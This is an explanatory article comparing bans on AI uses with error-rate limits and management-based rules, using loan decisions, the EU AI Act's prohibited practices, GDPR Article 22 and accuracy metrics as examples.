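# Banning AI from certain decisions versus regulating its error rates

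## What is the difference between banning a use of AI and limiting its errors?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help banks decide who gets a loan, employers whom to interview and courts whom to release before trial. Lawmakers who fear harm from such decisions can ban AI from certain decisions or uses, or they can allow the use and limit how often and how badly the system errs. The same law can include both approaches. The European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits some practices and sets conditions on many others.

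Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan. One possible rule bans the bank from letting AI decide her application, so a loan officer must decide it. A second rule lets an AI system decide if it gets no more than one decision in ten wrong. A third also lets AI decide and sets no limit on its error rate, but the bank must follow a legally required process: write down what could go wrong, test the system before using it, monitor the results and correct the faults it finds.

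Under a ban, an applicant gets a human decision, though not necessarily a correct one. An error limit makes a correct decision more likely across all applicants, but she may still be the one in ten whose decision is wrong. If the law prescribes only a process, the bank has to look for faults in its system, and how many remain depends on how well it looks.

### Four types of rule

A *domain ban* forbids AI from making or shaping a whole class of decisions, such as loan decisions or criminal sentences. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), the law professor Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum mention a proposed ban on using AI to process job applications.

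A *practice ban* is narrower. It forbids one way of using AI, defined by method, data or purpose, as the AI Act does with systems that infer employees' emotions at work. Under a practice ban, a bank could let AI decide on loans but could not give it the applicant's race. Coglianese and Crum use a ban on racial variables to show how such a rule can fail. A model can still learn to discriminate from other variables that correlate with race, such as postal codes, and a strict ban may keep developers from discovering this.

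A *performance standard* sets a result that a system must reach, such as a maximum error rate, and leaves the means open. These standards vary in precision. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004), a summary of a Harvard workshop of regulators and researchers, gives an example from the railways. A loose standard requires the railway to keep plants beside the track from becoming a fire hazard, while a tight one requires it to keep them at least three feet away. An inspector can check the tight standard by measuring the distance but needs judgement to enforce the loose one. For AI, "no more than one wrong decision in ten" would be a tight standard, whereas Article 15 of the AI Act sets a loose one by requiring "an appropriate level of accuracy".

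A *management-based rule* requires a firm to plan for, test for and monitor risks, without fixing the result or the design. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) described it as a duty to plan toward public goals, with freedom in how to reach them. Food safety law works this way in many places, because food plants differ too much for one set of instructions to suit them all. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) points out that people sometimes mislabel such rules "performance-based". The mistake matters here because a bank can complete every step of a prescribed process and still run a system that errs often, or meet an error limit without any process.

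### Means and ends

Since long before the debate about AI, scholars of regulation have sorted rules first by whether they govern means or ends. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a 2018 work by a committee of the US National Academies, a scientific advisory body, defines a means-based rule as one that requires a firm to take or avoid an action, and an ends-based rule as one that requires it to achieve or avoid an outcome. The framework then classifies rules by how much of the problem they address. A "micro" rule targets one contributor to the harm, while a "macro" rule targets the harm as a whole.

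An order to install a particular type of valve is a micro-means rule, and a cap on sulphur dioxide emissions is a micro-ends rule. A duty to run a safety management programme is a macro-means rule. Macro-ends rules include liability after an accident and the general duty of US employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards.

A performance standard for AI is like an emissions cap, and a management-based rule is like a required safety programme. A ban is like a rule requiring a particular valve, because it also dictates the firm's actions, by forbidding it to use AI for a certain decision or in a certain way. Coglianese and Crum instead mainly distinguish "guardrails", which include both bans and fixed performance levels, from management-based "leashes", which they prefer.

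Under this classification, a ban on AI is a micro-means rule. According to the National Academies committee, such rules give clear instructions and make compliance easy to monitor, but they are less directly connected to the harm that prompted the law. For example, a ban on AI in lending does not limit how many creditworthy applicants loan officers reject. A participant at the Harvard workshop called prescriptive rules a possible "fig leaf" because nobody may know what level of performance they produce.

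Performance standards target harm more directly, but they depend on measurement. Coglianese and colleagues report wide agreement at the workshop that these standards work well where someone can measure, evaluate and verify performance. A regulator can continuously monitor a smokestack's emissions, but has to rely on a model's predictions for the risk of a nuclear meltdown. Lending falls somewhere between, because a bank learns within months or years whether a borrower repays, but never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

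Real rules are also rarely purely one type or the other. The workshop participants pictured a spectrum from pure design standards, which dictate the method, to pure performance standards, with each rule placed by how much discretion it leaves the firm. Several thought performance standards were better in the vast majority of situations. A search for systematic studies comparing the two found none, so that preference rested on experience and argument.

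The word "standard" is one source of confusion. Kaminski and Selbst (2025) write in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that "A ban is not a standard." They use the word as lawyers do, to mean a norm that leaves room for interpretation when someone applies it. A requirement of "appropriate accuracy" is a standard in that sense, but a ban and an error limit of one in ten are not.

### What an error rate counts

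Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 100 of them would default. That share, 10%, is the *base rate*. An AI system flags the applicants it predicts will default, and the bank refuses them. A *false positive* is a flagged applicant who would have repaid. A *false negative* is an unflagged applicant who defaults. *Overall accuracy* is the share of all 1,000 applicants that the system classifies correctly.

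The table compares two invented systems with a bank that uses no system and approves everyone.

| Outcome for 1,000 applicants | Lenient system | Strict system | Approve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would default, refused (true positives) | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Would default, approved (false negatives) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Would repay, refused (false positives) | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Would repay, approved (true negatives) | 880 | 820 | 900 |
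| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Share of the 900 repayers refused | 2.2% | 8.9% | 0% |
| Share of the 100 defaulters approved | 80% | 20% | 100% |

The strict system, the lenient system and the bank that approves everyone each get exactly 100 decisions wrong, but their errors harm different people. The strict system refuses 60 more people who would have repaid their loans than the lenient one does. The lenient system approves 60 more loans that go bad, which costs the bank money and leaves borrowers with debts they cannot pay. A law that allows one wrong decision in ten permits either system. It also permits the bank to approve everyone without assessing anybody. A lawmaker who cares about wrongful refusals has to limit those errors, the false positives, specifically.

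Even separate limits on the two kinds of error don't control how the errors are distributed among borrowers. Suppose 200 of the 900 good borrowers live in one district. If the strict system's 80 wrongful refusals were spread evenly, about 18 would be in that district. If 60 were there instead, 30% of the district's good borrowers would be refused loans, compared with under 3% elsewhere, and every number in the table would stay the same.

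The base rate also matters. If only 20 of the 1,000 would default in a better year, and the strict system's two error rates stayed the same, it would catch 16 of the 20 and wrongly refuse 87 of the other 980. Overall accuracy would rise slightly, to about 91%, but more than four in five of the people it refused would have repaid, up from half. An accuracy figure describes a system together with the population it was tested on, so a change in the population can make the figure wrong even if the system stays the same.

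### Trained scores and general-purpose systems

The systems in the table could work in either of two ways. A conventional credit score comes from a model that developers fit to thousands of past loans with known outcomes. The model only turns a fixed set of fields, such as income and existing debts, into a number. The bank chooses the cut-off and can move it to approve more or fewer applicants with the same scores. A *general-purpose system*, such as a chatbot built on a large language model, takes the applicant's file and a question in ordinary words. Another user can have the same system rank job applicants or draft a letter. *JevRisk* (2026) moved a language model from money-laundering checks to credit risk by changing only the indicators, the case fields and the questions.

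How well the second method predicts varies a lot. Researchers usually report AUC, the chance that a system ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer; guessing gives 0.5. The language model in *JevRisk* scored 0.651 on loans issued in 2015. Three conventionally trained models scored lower after learning from 1,000 labelled loans. One overtook it when trained on 10,000 loans, and the other two did so only when trained on all 262,992. Other comparisons favour the trained model more clearly. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) found 0.73 for a trained model, against 0.61 to 0.67 for three small open language models. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model given a simple prompt to act as the borrower scored 0.505, no better than chance, while a trained model scored 0.643.

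These studies used different loans and different models, so their figures can't be used to rank the language models. They do suggest that a lender with many past loans still has good reason to train a model on them, while a lender with few records can get usable results from a general-purpose system almost immediately. This ease of use matters for regulation because a general-purpose system can start scoring credit without anyone having built a credit-scoring product.

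### Where the loan falls in the AI Act

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the Act prohibits, such as social scoring. The Act permits *high-risk systems*, including those that score people for credit, but imposes duties on testing, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. For credit scoring, these duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing. The Act imposes only transparency duties, or none, on all other systems.

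The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a *provider* as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. A software company that sells a credit score is a provider and the bank that buys it is a deployer, while a bank that builds a score for its own use is both.

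Much then depends on the *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve that purpose. This definition works for a credit score, which has one purpose, but works badly for a general-purpose system, since the same model may be good at summarising a contract and poor at judging a borrower. Kaminski and Selbst observe that the Act's core is designed for AI that one actor develops and another uses for a particular purpose, and that this design doesn't fit general-purpose systems. When a loan officer pastes an applicant's file into a chatbot, the officer chooses the purpose, and the provider may never have tested the chatbot on a loan.

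### What each approach can cost

A ban gives up the benefits of good AI systems. If loan officers would get 150 of 1,000 applications wrong and an AI system would get 100 wrong, a domain ban results in 50 more wrong decisions. This loss grows as AI improves, because a means-based rule leaves firms little room to adopt better systems. Coglianese and Crum emphasise this loss, using the example of cancer screening, where AI can find tumours that trained radiologists miss.

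A performance standard allows harmful systems if they pass a poor test. The test may count the wrong errors, as a limit on overall accuracy does in the table, or use applicants unlike those the bank will see. Firms also have reasons to choose tests that make their systems look good. A participant in the Harvard workshop warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm presents its models and data so that its approach appears to work, when a disinterested reader would find problems.

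Coglianese and colleagues advise regulators to weigh the consequences of getting the rule wrong, and suggest that prescribing the method may be better where the risk is high and existing technology is known to work well. A ban on AI in lending would leave decisions to loan officers, who take the place of the existing technology here. The case for the ban is weaker if officers refuse many people who would have repaid, and stronger if regulators cannot reliably find out how many such people the AI would refuse.

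## What does European law ban, and how absolute are the bans?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains the Act's bans, nearly all of which prohibit specific practices rather than the use of AI in a whole field. It does not stop banks from using AI for ordinary credit scoring, and it does not ban AI from hiring, school admissions, bail or sentencing as a whole. Some of the banned practices can still occur in any of these fields.

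The original eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover AI systems that:

- manipulate or deceive people in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm
- score people on their behaviour or characteristics, where the score leads to unfair treatment ("social scoring")
- predict that a person will commit a crime, solely from a profile or from personality traits
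- build face recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- infer people's emotions at work or in education
- sort people by biometric data (measurements of the body or behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking) to infer sensitive traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- identify people at a distance in public places, in real time, for the police

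The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more bans, on sexual imagery of real people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. There are now ten bans, or nine if the two newest are counted as one, as they seem to be on the Commission's web page.

The main guide to the original eight bans is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. They break each ban into conditions, and a system is banned only if it meets all of them. Seven of the bans cover placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service or using it. The eighth, the police ban, covers only use, so companies may still sell the equipment.

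No part of the Act applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to research before a system reaches the market.

### Social scoring

The ban on social scoring covers private firms as well as states. It concerns systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and produce a score that leads to worse treatment for some of them. The ban applies only if that treatment also occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

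The score can be a number, a ranking or a label. The ban can apply even if one organisation produces the score and another uses it, or if a human takes part in the decision, as long as the AI's score plays a sufficiently important role. In one of the European Commission's examples of a banned practice, a municipality withdraws benefits from residents it rates as untrustworthy, partly because they returned library books late or did too little volunteering. In another, a welfare agency looks for fraud using facts such as whether a claimant has an internet connection or a spouse of a certain nationality. The agency is allowed, however, to look for fraud using lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit.

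The ban depends little on accuracy. If having an internet connection did help to predict fraud, a limit on errors would encourage the agency to keep using that fact, because dropping it would mean more mistakes. The ban would still discourage its use. The Commission asks for an "apparent connection" between the data and the purpose, which suggests that a statistical link to fraud is not enough to make the data relevant.

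The ban does not cover credit scoring that relies on income, expenses and other financial circumstances and complies with consumer law. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit already bars lenders from using data from social networks or sensitive data such as health records. The ban does apply to a credit agency that decides on a housing loan using unrelated personal characteristics. A designer can avoid the ban by removing data with no evident link to the purpose of the scoring, or by making the consequences of a low score milder. In an inspection, the provider and the deployer must show that the scoring is legitimate.

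This ban is unclear for a means-based rule, because someone has to judge in each case whether two contexts are related and whether a penalty is proportionate.

### Predicting crime

The Act bans AI that assesses or predicts a person's risk of committing a criminal offence based "solely" on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or movements.

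Recital 42, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, ties the ban to the presumption of innocence. It says people should be judged on their actual behaviour, not on behaviour that AI predicts solely from their profile, including traits such as nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car. This objection of principle applies even to a system that predicts crime very accurately, because the system would still treat people as suspects for things they had not done. The European Commission also warns that predictions from historical crime data can repeat the biases in those data.

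The ban explicitly exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Using other information can also mean that a prediction is not based "solely" on a profile, but the Commission wants that information to be "real, substantial and meaningful", so that police cannot avoid the ban by adding a token fact. A police tool that marks children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high risk score would probably be illegal.

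An AI tool that helps judges decide on pretrial detention would probably be legal. In the Commission's example, the developers trained the tool on the criminal histories of people in similar cases, along with factors such as age group, income and employment status. The decision about the accused then depends partly on how other people behaved, which is hard to reconcile with Recital 42. The tool falls outside the ban because a human judge decides and the case already contains facts about an alleged crime. The ban thus requires some evidence of conduct before AI contributes to the decision, but it does not limit how much weight a profile may then carry.

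Designers can avoid the ban in other ways. A system can predict where crimes will happen, but the ban applies again if it uses a neighbourhood's score to profile someone who lives there. It can also assess companies, or predict administrative offences such as minor traffic violations. A shop or bank can profile customers to protect its own interests if it is neither trying to predict a specific crime nor acting for the police. A bank that is legally required to screen customers for money laundering can fall under the ban unless it keeps to the data and human checks specified in the anti-money-laundering rules.

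### Inferring emotions at work and in education

An employer may not use AI to infer the emotions or intentions of its workers, and a school or university may not do so with its students. The European Commission interprets "workplace" to include job applicants, volunteers and the self-employed, and "education" to include admissions.

The Commission also reads the ban as covering only systems that work from biometric data, a condition that does not appear in the ban's wording. It takes this condition from the Act's separate definition of emotion recognition systems, for consistency. Oddly, this makes software that infers anger from the rhythm of an employee's typing illegal, but leaves software that infers it from the typed words outside the ban. The Court of Justice could still reject this reading.

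The two exceptions, for medical and safety reasons, are narrow. Therapeutic use requires a certified medical device. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not count. An employer may not monitor general stress levels or look for burnout, but it may watch for dangerous stress in someone operating hazardous machinery if it does not reuse the data to appraise their work.

The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education rests partly on error. Recital 44 cites serious doubts about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person is inconsistent. If that were the only reason, a performance standard might be enough, and the ban should lapse once the systems became reliable. But the Act lets shops use the same technology on customers, whose emotions are no easier to read than those of staff.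 The difference is that employers and schools have power over workers and students, who cannot easily refuse, and better accuracy would not change that.

A designer can avoid the ban by building a system that detects fatigue or pain, which the Act treats as physical states, or one that reports that a person is smiling without concluding that they are happy. An employer may also use emotion recognition to train staff, if the results never reach the people who assess or promote those staff.

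### Live identification by the police

Remote biometric identification means identifying people by comparing their face, voice or gait with a database, usually from a distance and without their active involvement. The ban applies to doing this in real time, in publicly accessible places, for law enforcement.

The Act then allows three purposes, where the use is strictly necessary:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
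- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect or offender in one of sixteen listed types of serious crime, such as murder, rape or drug trafficking, if national law allows a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even for these purposes, a country must first pass a law that permits the use. Without one, the ban has no exceptions there. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system, then get approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours, but if approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results. Each use must have limits on time, area and the people sought, and no decision that harms someone legally may rest on the system's output alone.

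In practice this is close to a licensing scheme. In the European Commission's example of a busy city festival, the police may not scan the crowd in the hope of finding wanted criminals, but they may be able to look for a particular drug trafficker they have reason to expect there.

The police can most easily avoid the ban on real-time identification by waiting. Cameras that scan everyone entering a concert identify people in real time, but if the police run the recording through the same software after an incident, other safeguards apply instead of the ban. The Commission considers the delay long enough at least once the person has probably left the place. Recital 32 helps explain the distinction, since it notes that live systems act immediately and leave little chance to check or correct a match. It also mentions the concern that people who feel watched will stay away from protests, but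 that fear depends much less on whether the police search the footage today or next week. The Commission accepts that the Act would not ban the police from identifying the organiser of an unannounced protest from recorded footage. Human rights law might still forbid this, as the European Court of Human Rights decided in a similar case against Russia.

Nor does the ban have the same force throughout the EU. Ireland and Denmark have treaty opt-outs that allow them not to apply it.

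### What escapes the bans

Small changes in the facts can determine whether Article 5 bans a use of AI. The examples in this table come from the European Commission.

| Ban | Forbidden | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | A life insurer sets premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank | A car insurer charges more because a device in the car records dangerous driving |
| Crime prediction | Police predict terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Police predict which parts of a city will have more burglaries |
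| Emotion recognition | A call centre tracks its employees' anger | A call centre tracks its customers' anger |
| Live identification | A shopping mall looks for shoplifters on behalf of the police | A shopping mall looks for shoplifters on its own behalf |

According to the Commission, most systems that benefit from an exception to a ban count as high-risk. So do emotion recognition outside work and education, and police searches of recorded footage. A provider that changes its system enough to avoid a ban should therefore come under the Act's high-risk duties instead.

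The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for all the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, employment and law enforcement. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. A system in a field like hiring that narrowly escapes one of the original bans therefore faces no high-risk duties until two years and ten months after that ban took effect. The bans also cover systems already on the market, whereas the high-risk duties will apply to systems already on the market when the duties start only if their design later changes significantly, or by 2 August 2030 if they are for public authorities.

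The delay was partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A provider can hardly show "an appropriate level of accuracy" without an agreed way to measure it, but a ban on inferring a worker's mood does not require one. The two new bans took effect little more than four months after publication.

Accounts differ on when the regulation was adopted. According to the Council of the European Union (2026), Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, took its decision on 29 June. The version in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, is dated 8 July. The regulation appeared there on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

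### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks an Article 5 ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches of the Act, the ceiling is €15 million or 3%. Each member state decides whether and how far authorities can fine its public bodies. This is a large gap for crime prediction and live identification, where the main users are the police.

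The European Commission concludes that the scope of the bans should be read narrowly, because they carry the highest fines in the AI Act and interfere most with other people's freedom. But it also reads some exceptions narrowly, such as those to the ban on emotion recognition, which makes the bans broader.

Enforcement started slowly. For the first six months there were no fines and no authorities to check compliance, but people could already ask a national court to stop a banned practice. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities. Almost a year later, the European Parliament and Council still listed the late creation of national authorities among the Act's problems. There has been little enforcement so far to show how regulators will apply the conditions, and many of the examples above are hypothetical.

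Data protection law has stopped some uses of AI that Article 5 does not cover. The European Commission cites two examples. A French court ruled against a trial of face recognition at the gates of two schools, and the Dutch data protection authority acted against a supermarket that used the technology to catch shoplifters.

### Decisions without a human

An older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies directly to the loan. Since 2018, it has given people "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision, meaning one made without meaningful human involvement, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

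Lawyers have long disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR is a ban or a right. If it is only a right to object, a bank can automate every loan refusal and bring in a loan officer when somebody complains, whereas a ban would require the bank to have a legal justification before it automates any. The word "right" and the article's place in the chapter on individuals' rights suggest that it is only a right to object. The exceptions suggest that it is a ban, because an exception for people who consent would have little point if the rule protected only people who object. The EU's data protection authorities treated the article as a ban in their 2018 guidelines, and the Court of Justice agreed in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores.

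The ban has three exceptions. A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person gives explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion.

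A bank can also avoid Article 22 altogether by giving a loan officer real power over the outcome, regardless of how often that officer is right. The rule forbids leaving a person out of the decision, not a field or a technique, so it doesn't fit the definition of a domain ban or a practice ban very well.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of the situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The draft would also let a company count automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. That would settle a dispute in favour of lenders, who otherwise have to explain why a loan officer could not do the work. The July 2026 regulation from the same package amended the AI Act and laws on aviation and machinery but did not change Article 22.

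The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU but has since narrowed its restriction on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 and confined the general restriction to significant decisions that use sensitive data. For other significant decisions, an organisation can rely on almost any of the usual legal grounds for processing data, so it no longer needs to show consent, necessity for a contract or a specific law. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British bank that uses only financial data can therefore automate its refusals and need involve a person only if an applicant asks afterwards.

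### Bans outside the AI Act

Bans elsewhere also usually target uses. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined rules relevant to general-purpose AI in places that host no leading AI developer. Their sample includes the EU but not the United States or China. They found that prohibitions target uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Only 22% of all the provisions they mapped are in binding law, but this figure also covers rules on risk assessment, evaluation and incident reporting, so it is not the share of prohibitions that are binding.

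Schwab and colleagues object that authorities can enforce bans of this kind only after harm occurs. This is less true of the AI Act than of a rule that covers only use, because most of the Act's bans also apply when a provider puts a system on the market. For example, an authority can act against an emotion recognition product for offices before any office has installed it.

Illinois came closer to a domain ban in August 2025, when it prohibited the use of AI to provide therapy. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions by itself, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The law has no exemption for chatbots that perform well. But licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, and for drafting treatment plans if they review and approve them. The law also excludes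 self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy, so a developer may be able to avoid the ban by describing its product differently.

A French law of 2019 protects judges and court clerks by forbidding anyone to reuse their names from published rulings to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional behaviour. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. The ban depends on the data and the purpose, so it applies whether someone uses a language model or a spreadsheet, and however accurate the results are. People may still study the rulings of a whole court without singling out its judges. France has also protected the people being judged since 1978, by barring its courts from basing a decision that assesses someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality.

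## How can a law set a limit on errors?

Unlike a ban on using AI for loans, a limit on errors requires a number. For that number to be meaningful, someone must decide which errors count, how to measure them, whom to test the system on, how sure the tester has to be, and who keeps checking after release. The AI Act makes accuracy a legal duty but leaves most of these decisions to the provider.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (*Article 15*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The article sets no maximum error rate. The Commission's *Recital 74* page adds only that the level should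 suit the system's intended purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art".

Accuracy in the Act also means more than the share of correct answers. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) cites the Commission's request for technical standards, which defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. Speed can also count. In a connected car, for example, a correct output that comes too late can still cause harm (Schnurr, 2025, *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*).

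### Who chooses the number

Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to requiring a number. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test a high-risk system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Providers define these metrics and thresholds themselves. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who makes that judgment. In most cases the provider also assesses its own compliance, though some systems need approval from an outside body.

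Article 15 is therefore worded like a loose performance standard but works largely as a management-based rule. A company that sells credit scores picks a limit, writes down its reasons and tests the score against that limit. Choosing in advance restrains the company, because it cannot wait for the results and then pick the measure that makes its product look best. But it can still pick a lenient limit, and a national authority would then have to argue that it was inappropriate.

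Harmonised standards are meant to supply the missing detail. These are technical documents that two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to use them, but once the Official Journal lists a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the matching legal duties. EU product legislation has long set the required result and left standards to explain how to reach it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think this is harder for AI than for lifts or machinery, because what counts as accurate enough depends so much on the use and on value judgements.

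The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. As of 21 October 2026, one harmonised standard existed and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's briefing on the Act's timeline. That standard is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

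EN 18286 covers quality management. BSI, the British standards body, links it to Article 17 of the Act in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). That article concerns how a provider organises its work rather than how often its systems err.

The accuracy standard is at a much earlier stage. CEN and CENELEC first planned to cover accuracy and robustness in one document. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page of DIN, the German standards body, lists accuracy as a separate project that began on 4 August 2026, sixteen months before the high-risk duties start to apply. The summary on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes terminology, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". A document this general is unlikely to contain an error limit for a particular use, such as credit scoring or medical imaging.

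A related draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), circulated for comment in May, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg, lists more specialised standards that are on the way, including methods for evaluating the accuracy of computer vision and language systems. But these are organised by technology, and a bank needs to know how many wrongful refusals are too many. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard likewise to help mainly with procedure and to leave the hard choices to providers and, eventually, to enforcement agencies.

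There is also a dispute over who writes the standards. A complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, that the public could not see who sat on the responsible committee, whose interests they represented or what its minutes contained. The complainant alleged that big technology companies dominated the work. In November 2026 the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. Who writes the standards matters more if they set limits, because some companies would have helped to write the limits they must meet.

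### Which errors, and how to weigh them

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough:

- which metrics to use
- how to balance them against each other
- how to measure them on representative data
- where to set the threshold for acceptance

They call these choices "techno-normative", because each is a technical decision that also settles whose harm counts for more.

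The paper's main example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles. One app had a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. But melanoma is so rare that a program could score about as well by always answering "no melanoma", much as the bank that approved everyone was 90% accurate.

Two common alternatives to overall accuracy are *precision*, the share of flagged cases that have the feature, and *recall*, the share of cases with the feature that the system flags. A patient with melanoma needs high recall. With low precision, more healthy people worry and have unnecessary examinations.

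The two invented credit systems from earlier show why the choice of metric matters. Both classify 90% of applicants correctly, and both have a precision of 50%, since half the people each one refuses would have defaulted. Recall is 20% for the lenient system and 80% for the strict one. The F1 score, a popular metric that combines precision and recall, is 0.29 for the lenient system and 0.62 for the strict one. A regulator using F1 would therefore prefer the strict system, although it wrongly refuses 80 people and the lenient system only 20.

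A regulator could instead give each type of error a weight. If a bad loan counts twice as much as a wrongful refusal, the strict system does less harm, with a score of 120 against 180. If a wrongful refusal counts twice as much, the scores swap. The data can't determine which weighting is right. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that weighting errors makes sense only if people can compare the two harms on one scale, which is controversial when one is a patient's death and the other is a loss of efficiency in a health service.

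Setting a separate limit for each type of error makes the choice easier to see, but the regulator still has to decide how strict each limit should be. Separate limits for different groups of people raise a further problem, because some measures of fairness conflict. A law can also require audits that compare how often people in each group succeed, rather than measure errors, as New York City does for hiring tools.

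### Whom to test on

An error rate from a test applies only to people like those in the test. The usual precaution is stratified sampling, which gives the test data the same proportions of, say, men and women or sick and healthy people as the whole dataset. This becomes difficult when several characteristics matter at once, because a test set can contain the right shares of women and of Black patients but still include too few Black women to reveal a problem that affects them.

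Less obvious choices, such as how the data are divided, also change the result. If the data contain several photographs of one patient's moles, some may end up in the training data and others in the test. The system is then tested partly on patients it has already seen, so its score is a poorer guide to how it will perform on new ones. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest dividing the data by patient in such cases, though this makes it harder to balance the photographs in other respects, such as the device that took them.

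The Act partly addresses this. Its rules on data require test data suited to the system's intended purpose, and Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires accuracy figures for the "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The Act does not specify how large or varied the test must be.

### Three kinds of threshold

A law can set an *absolute rate*, a fixed limit such as one wrong decision in ten. It can also set a *state-of-the-art* threshold, which requires a system to do about as well as other good systems for the same task, or require *human parity*, which means the system must err no more often than the people who would otherwise decide.

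Whether an AI system passes a legal test can depend on what the law compares it with. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 loan applications wrong, while loan officers get 150 wrong and established rival systems get 80 wrong. The system would pass a test that requires fewer errors than loan officers make, but fail one that requires it to be at least as accurate as its established rivals.

| Threshold | Most errors allowed per 1,000 | Does the system pass? | What the regulator needs to know |
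|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rate of one in ten | 100 | Yes, just | The system's error rate |
| State of the art | 80 | No | The error rates of rival systems |
| Human parity | 150 | Yes | The error rate of loan officers |

Absolute rates work well for some medical devices. The international standard for home blood glucose meters, ISO 15197 (2013), requires at least 95% of readings to fall within 15% of a laboratory's measurement, or within 15 milligrams per decilitre when glucose is low. It also requires at least 99% of readings to fall in the parts of an error chart where a mistake would have little or no effect on the patient's health. The standard therefore allows small errors but very few dangerous ones. It can set these rates because the task is always the same and a laboratory can quickly check the answer.

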